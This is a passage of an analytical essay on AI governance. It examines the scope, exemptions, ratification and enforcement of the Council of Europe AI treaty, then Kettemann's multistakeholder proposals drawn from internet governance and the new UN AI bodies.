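If the software company sells a similar model to private landlords for screening tenants, it no longer acts for a public authority. The state can then either apply the same principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It must do one or the other and announce its choice in a declaration, which it can change at any time. But under the explanatory report, voluntary measures can count as appropriate, so one country may give the rejected tenant a right to complain while another encourages landlords to follow a code of conduct.

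The declarations on private companies already differ. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty's entry in a Dutch government database, includes three. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies in full. The EU will do so by implementing its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to submit their declarations.

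The treaty is even looser on security, since states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. If an intelligence service used the city's fraud model to look for spies, the state would not have to apply the treaty to that use, but the treaty would still cover the model's use on housing claims.

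National defence falls outside the treaty, as it does outside the Council's founding statute. Kettemann and Böck therefore cannot use the treaty to support their argument against autonomous weapons under the right to life, and have to rely on the older human rights treaties.

The treaty exempts research and development until a system becomes available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. The treaty would not apply if the company tested its fraud model on archived files, but it would if the tests could stop payments to real claimants. The exemption is less clear for an AI developer that runs a powerful unreleased model on its own computers. If the model could break into other people's systems during a test, a lawyer could argue that the exemption does not apply. The wording allows this reading, but it would have no effect unless governments adopted it.

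A less noticed clause lets federal states reserve the right to take on obligations only as far as their constitutional division of powers allows. The treaty must still apply to the central government. But where a matter belongs to the regions and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government only has to inform them of the treaty and encourage them to act. Regional and local authorities often run benefits programmes, so in some federations the treaty might not require the city to do anything.

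### One ratification

None of these obligations is in force yet, although some websites say otherwise. By 23 October 2026, according to Overheid.nl, twenty states and the EU had signed the treaty, but only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU did so on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău. The treaty enters into force three to four months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Even if the four remaining ratifications all came in December 2026, it could not enter into force before April 2027.

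A signature alone commits a government to little beyond not undermining the treaty's purpose, and it does not reliably predict ratification. The United States, for instance, signed on the first day, in the last months of the Biden administration, and more than two years later had not ratified.

### Is it too weak?

Finke, one of the treaty's defenders, called it a starting point rather than a perfect end product. As a framework convention, it sets out general principles and expressly allows states to add more specific agreements later. It also gives governments outside the EU, many of which have no comprehensive AI law, a list of what their laws must achieve. The rules on contractors, information and complaints could be a real improvement for a claimant in one of those countries.

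Critics object that governments gave up too much to reach agreement. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who represented civil society in the drafting, told Reuters when the treaty opened for signature that it had been watered down into broad principles. She singled out the national security exemption and the weaker scrutiny of private companies. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report from the Berlin think tank GPPi, credits the treaty with being flexible and technology-neutral, but expects its exemptions, including one for "most private sector activities", to limit its effect.

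Companies are not strictly exempt, because every party has a duty to address the risks they create. But a state can fulfil that duty with voluntary measures, which may feel much like an exemption to the rejected tenant. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention's status as an international treaty negotiated within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. That helps to explain the choice it gives governments, but the choice is still just as much of a problem for Kettemann's argument, which relies on states to apply human rights law to companies.

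In its declaration, the EU accepted the strict option for companies, but it will meet its requirements through the AI Act, which it had already passed. The treaty would add most in countries without such a law, but those countries may prefer the looser option. Norway is an encouraging exception, though it is closely tied to the EU's single market and was likely to adopt similar rules anyway.

Enforcement is weak too. The Conference of the Parties has no fixed timetable. It can recommend how to interpret the treaty, and governments should consider its recommendations in good faith but need not follow them. If two states disagree about the treaty, they have to settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful means they both accept. The treaty creates no court or other international body to hear complaints, and a state can leave on about three months' notice. GPPi (2026) concluded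 in a policy brief that the treaty's success will depend on whether its tools and mechanisms, including the voluntary HUDERIA, provide enough structure to put its principles into practice.

People in the Council's own member states can still go to the European Court of Human Rights, which puts them in a better position than American or Japanese claimants, who have no such court. The claimant could argue there that the city had discriminated against her or invaded her privacy. The court cannot rule on breaches of the AI treaty as such, but it has often interpreted the European Convention in the light of other treaties, even ones that the state concerned had not ratified. If it did the same here, the AI treaty could shape binding judgments without an enforcement system of its own. This would fit Kettemann's argument well, since judges would be working out what an existing right requires of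 a new technology.

The Council has also begun to work out the details in soft law. A December 2025 guidance note on generative AI sets out specific measures for one right, freedom of expression. Kettemann is not known to have drafted it. Such notes can give regulators and companies much more precise guidance than the treaty's principles, but they are not legally binding.

### How global is it?

The negotiators called for a "globally applicable legal framework" in the preamble. At the signing, the Council's then Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, more accurately described an open treaty with "a potentially global reach", as quoted by Irish Tech News. Of the twenty states that have signed, fifteen are members of the Council, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No African country has signed, and neither China nor India took part in the negotiations.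 Coverage within Europe is wide, since all the Council's members except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have either signed or belong to the EU.

Countries that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party consents to inviting them. This could keep out governments that want the prestige of a human rights treaty without the obligations. It also makes the treaty unlikely to bind China, although China adopted the UNESCO Recommendation.

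Kettemann gave a lecture on the treaty's potential in Innsbruck on 28 April 2025, and its title described the treaty as the first global AI treaty. Only the title is public, so it is unclear whether he meant that the treaty is already global or hoped that it would become so. It is also unclear what he thinks of the choice on private companies and the exemptions for security and defence.

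## Who should make the rules: internet governance, the UN and AI

Governments negotiated and adopted the Framework Convention, while companies and civil society groups attended as observers. This is multilateral governance, in which states make the decisions even if they consult others. Kettemann comes from internet governance, which has a multistakeholder tradition in which companies, civil society, technical experts and academics take part in making the rules alongside governments. He has tried for years to connect the two approaches, and he wants open procedures for AI as well. How much such procedures would change depends on what taking part involves, which varies a lot even among internet institutions.

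### Talking and deciding

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly UN conference that anyone can attend. Participants discuss topics such as cybersecurity and AI, but they make no decisions. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, governments agreed to set it up. Kleinwächter, Kettemann and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Pollination in Cyberspace and the Internet Governance “Spaghetti-Ball”*, explain why the governments gave it no powers. The governments could agree on a place for discussion but not on who should oversee the internet. They also feared that a forum with powers would become "an intergovernmental battlefield", and hoped that people would speak more freely if they didn't have to settle anything. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the forum permanent, still without powers.

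ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, decides which endings, such as .com or .berlin, web addresses can have, and who runs them. Companies, technical experts and representatives of ordinary users draft its policies and choose nearly all of its board. Governments advise the board through a committee.

In 2012 the online retailer Amazon applied to ICANN to run the domain ending .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected because Amazon is also the name of a region they share with several other countries. ICANN's committee of governments advised against the application, and its board rejected it in 2014. Amazon then used ICANN's review procedure. In 2017 the reviewers found that the board had not independently examined whether the governments had good public policy reasons for objecting, and in 2019 the board let the application go ahead. In a multilateral organisation, Amazon could have lobbied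 governments but would have had no procedure for getting their objection set aside.

The case also shows that multistakeholder governance need not favour the public over business. According to the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), nobody used the word "multistakeholder" when ICANN was founded in 1998, but people often spoke of "privatization". Participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, represented themselves rather than stakeholder groups, and their ideas were supposed to win on merit. The internet governance scholar Roxana Radu starts her history of the field even earlier, with the private actors who assigned domain names in the 1980s, seemingly ad hoc. So the parts of internet governance that make decisions began as private self-government, and people later described them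 as a partnership of all stakeholders.

### Law, private rules and technical standards

In his 2020 book, Kettemann treats laws, private rules and technical standards as parts of one normative order. The laws range from local statutes to the few rules of international law that no state may set aside, and the private rules include platforms' terms of service.

A dispute about browsers, which is not his example, shows how the three interact. When someone types in a web address, the browser looks up the matching numerical address, and for decades it did so without encryption. In 2018 the IETF published a standard for encrypting these lookups, and in 2019 Mozilla announced that it would make encryption the default in its Firefox browser in the United States. British internet providers objected because they relied on readable lookups to block child abuse images and sites that courts had ordered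 them to block. Mozilla then assured the British government that it had no plans to make encryption the default there. Engineers had written a standard that protected privacy, and a company had decided who would get it by default. Together, these decisions could have made a court order less effective without any change in the law.

Kettemann's theory comes from a Frankfurt research group that studied how political orders are justified to the people who live under them. He judges a rule's legitimacy by whether it is coherent, fits the other norms of the order, and serves the order's purpose. Parliamentary approval or effectiveness alone does not make a rule legitimate. Human rights matter to the second criterion, since a standard or company policy that conflicts with them does not fit the order's other norms.

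This test is useful for judging an existing rule but less useful for deciding who should write the next one, because a small group of experts could produce a perfectly coherent rule without consulting anyone else. In the browser dispute, both sides could also appeal to human rights, one to privacy and the other to the protection of children, so someone still had to choose between them, and Mozilla did.

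The theory describes well what happens when too many people write rules at once. In *The Normative Order of the Internet*, a short paper with the same title as the book, Kettemann calls norms that merely duplicate each other "froth" and more serious conflicts "friction". In 18 declarations he found 22 issues that the drafters had framed as norms without referring to language agreed earlier. Each new variation slightly weakens existing commitments. The 173 sets of AI ethics guidelines he mentions in his UNESCO study look like froth on a larger scale.

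### How norms get promoted

Radu, Kettemann and colleagues (2021) coined the word "normfare" in *Normfare*, the introduction to a journal issue they edited. They use it to describe "the assiduous development of norms of very different character" by platforms, standard-setters and states. They build on the idea of the norm entrepreneur, someone who promotes a new standard of behaviour until others accept it, and examine how such people create and justify norms and how others resist.

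In 2017, for example, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from cyberattacks by states. Governments did not negotiate one, but Microsoft did get them to discuss its ideas. In 2018 it joined other companies in publicly promising not to help governments attack innocent people online, and later that year it supported a French declaration on security in cyberspace that many governments also signed.

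People with much less money have tried the same thing. The special issue includes Corinne Cath's study of human rights advocacy in the IETF, according to UNU-CRIS's *Norm Entrepreneurship in Internet Governance*. In 2017 Cath and Niels ten Oever had published through the IETF's research arm a long list of questions for engineers, such as whether a protocol would make it easier to censor or identify people. The list helps translate rights into technical choices, a step that critics find missing from Kettemann's approach, but engineers are free to ignore it.

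The term "normfare" describes how influence works, without implying that it should work that way. One persistent advocate can succeed, but a company can employ hundreds of advocates.

### A "post office" for the UN

Kettemann has himself tried to influence the UN's rules, usually with the communication scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter and with Max Senges, who worked for Google. Their 2018 paper, *The Time is Right for Europe to Take the Lead*, begins with a chapter on a "crisis" in internet governance. For the IGF's 2019 meeting in Berlin, Kleinwächter, Kettemann and colleagues edited *Towards a Global Framework for Cyber Peace and Digital Cooperation*, which has a preface by UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

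By then, Guterres had received a report from a panel on digital cooperation led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. The panel proposed three designs, reproduced in EuroDIG's *Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation*. One would expand the IGF and give it its own trust fund and a secretariat linked to Guterres's office. Another would connect existing bodies in a looser network that covered every stage of a norm, from design to possible enforcement by the authorities.

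Germany and the United Arab Emirates ran a consultation on the designs. Kettemann, Kleinwächter, Senges and Jörg Schweiger of DENIC, which manages the .de domain, submitted a "Multistakeholder Statement from Germany" in 2020 and published a shorter version as the "Spaghetti-Ball" article. They thought that the IGF had worked well as a marketplace for ideas, but that nobody was responsible for getting those ideas to negotiators. Negotiators worked in separate "silos" on cybersecurity, trade or AI and risked producing contradictory rules.

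Their main proposal was a "Cooperation Accelerator", a group of 20 people who would work like a post office. Each of five world regions would send one person from each of four stakeholder groups. The group would pass messages from the IGF to governments in negotiations and bring reports back. The authors also wanted to:

- turn the IGF's existing working groups into "policy incubators" with a charter, a manager and administrative support;
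- link existing databases in an "observatory of observatories", with a help desk for governments;
- put an executive committee of at most ten people on top of the forum's advisory group, which had nearly 70 members and mostly planned the annual programme.

They did not want a single treaty for cyberspace. They pictured each issue as a strand of spaghetti with a multistakeholder end and a multilateral end, and the sauce as a shared commitment to international law, human rights and multistakeholder cooperation.

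If the accelerator had existed when the Council of Europe was negotiating its AI treaty, an IGF working group could have drafted a rule on testing welfare systems and sent it to the negotiators. They might have rejected it, but they would have received "a strong invitation" to explain why. An explanation would have been of some use, since people could then have argued with the negotiators' reasons. But the negotiators could have declined the invitation, so the proposal improves communication without changing who holds power.

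It was also realistic. Kettemann and his co-authors pointed out that Japan had already used the Berlin forum to gather ideas for its G20 initiative on data flows, and that an IGF group had presented its cybersecurity report to UN negotiators in New York. In July 2020 *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation*, a draft by the governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates, brought together the results of the consultation. The post office was never set up, but two years later Guterres appointed a small Leadership Panel for the IGF. It resembles the executive committee the four had proposed, although other people had also proposed a high-level body.

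### From New York to Geneva

In 2023, while the UN was collecting ideas for the Global Digital Compact, Kettemann contributed a paper that HIIG lists as coming from "Austria's multi-stakeholder internet community". The title includes none of the group's demands, and a joint submission would not necessarily reflect his own opinions. He is also active in the Austrian IGF. In April 2025 he gave a talk there titled "Messages from Innsbruck" to the European and global forums, and in May 2026 he helped open its meeting in Salzburg, which covered AI and digital sovereignty, according to IGF Austria's *Internet Governance Forum Austria 2026* (2026).

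States negotiated the Compact among themselves after consulting others. In July 2024 the internet pioneers Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, among others, complained in an open letter that the process gave people outside government too small a role. Member states adopted the Compact two months later, promising to set up two new bodies for AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025.

The first is an independent scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks once a year. They may not tell governments what to do, and their mandate excludes military AI. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments and other stakeholders discuss international cooperation. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each Dialogue results in a summary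 by its chairs. After the second, governments are supposed to consult on common priorities.

This is surprisingly close to the 2020 plan. In both, many people discuss their ideas, someone records them, and governments decide what to do next. The 2020 plan would also have invited governments to report back on what became of those ideas, but could not have required them to.

The new bodies do give every country a seat, unlike most AI initiatives. Only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI governance, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading initiatives outside the UN. For these countries, the multilateral part of the process may matter more than the multistakeholder part, because their governments had no say before.

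The UN's universal membership does not guarantee the support of its most powerful member, the United States. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel, but the General Assembly approved the appointment by 117 votes to 2. Global Challenges' *Global Internet Governance* describes the United States, China and Russia as more inclined to seek a decisive advantage in AI than to work together.

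On 12 June 2026, a few weeks before the Geneva meeting, Kettemann spoke about multilateral and multistakeholder governance of technology at the annual conference of Austrian international lawyers. HIIG lists the talk as "A global regulatory framework is not yet appropriate", with a German subtitle that contrasts the two principles. The quotation marks suggest that he was quoting someone, but HIIG does not name a source. The programme, University of Graz's *49. Österreichischer Völkerrechtstag* (2026), gives only the subtitle, and the organisers' report, University of Graz's *49th Austrian International Law Conference in Ossiach* (2026), does not summarise his argument. It is therefore unclear whether he agreed with the phrase, or whether it refers to AI at all, since he also works on quantum technology.

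In 2020 Kettemann saw no need for a single treaty on cyberspace, and in 2021 he thought states were not ready for binding global rules on AI. But his 2025 lecture on the Council of Europe's treaty was about the treaty's potential. These earlier statements don't establish what he said in June.

### Does the model work for AI?

In his UNESCO study, Kettemann calls the open process behind the Recommendation a significant gain in legitimacy and "best practice" for making international norms. He points out that people from outside government could contribute over two years, including at several regional hearings. But he describes the process as a negotiation between governments, then in the next sentence as a multistakeholder approach ("Multi-Stakeholder-Ansatz"). The first description fits the decisive stage better, because government experts settled the wording and only states could adopt the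 Recommendation.

Consultation can still improve a text, because someone who has lost benefits because of a faulty model may know things that no diplomat does. But she can't tell whether anyone used what she said, and she has no remedy if the negotiators delete her point. Giving outside organisations a vote wouldn't obviously be more democratic, since voters can remove the German government but not a consumer association or Google. The case for outside voices is stronger where a government doesn't answer to voters at all, though such a government is also unlikely to listen to them.

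A reasonable compromise would be to leave the final decision to governments but require them to publish the contributions and their reasons for rejecting the main ones. Kettemann and his co-authors came close to this with their reports back to the IGF, but they would have had to make the reports compulsory.

Kettemann seems to want civil society and other outside groups to help negotiate technical standards, not just be consulted on them. The EU already pays some consumer groups and trade unions to take part in European standard-setting. But the national standards bodies have the votes, and a committee can spend years on a single text. A company can assign an engineer to it full time, while a small charity may have one person for all of its technology work. Even the 2020 statement had a Google employee among its four authors, which shows who can usually afford to be present, though it doesn't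 make the proposal wrong. The plan would have given business only five of the 20 seats in the accelerator, which limits a company's votes but not the size of its staff. Public money for the weaker groups would help more than additional seats.

A deeper objection is that AI has nothing like the domain name system. The internet needs one agreed list of web address endings, because if two organisations gave .amazon to different owners, the same address could lead to two different websites. Nearly everyone therefore has a strong reason to accept ICANN's decisions, even those they dislike. By contrast, two AI companies can follow different safety rules and both of their models will work, and a company that leaves an AI forum doesn't lose access to anything.

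Some parts of AI do need common standards. Agents from different companies, for example, need shared protocols to use each other's data and tools. In December 2025 Anthropic gave one such protocol to a new foundation that it had started with OpenAI and another company. This looks a lot like the early internet, where private firms also played a leading role. But a protocol determines how an agent connects to a bank's computers, not whether the bank should let it reject loan applications. The IGF's methods are easier to transfer to AI than ICANN's because the IGF never depended on a technical core, but unfortunately only ICANN has the power to decide.

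The concentration of computing power makes this harder. Thousands of separate networks had to cooperate to make the internet work, whereas a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, can train the most advanced AI models. They can join a forum, help write its recommendations and then carry on as before. But governments can supervise a few companies with enormous data centres more easily than millions of website owners. That is a reason to prefer national laws and treaties to multistakeholder agreements for the rules these companies would most like to avoid, such as compulsory tests before release. Outsiders are still useful, because officials who rely only on the companies for information will miss things.

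Kettemann's own starting point supports the same conclusion. Human rights treaties give duties to states, and a state can't escape them by handing a decision to a multistakeholder group. ICANN has promised in its bylaws to respect human rights, but only as far as the applicable law already requires. If a multistakeholder group recommended a weak standard for welfare systems and a city used it to stop a tenant's rent support, the tenant could not sue the group for violating the treaties. She would have to sue the city, and the state would have to answer for a rule it had written with others.
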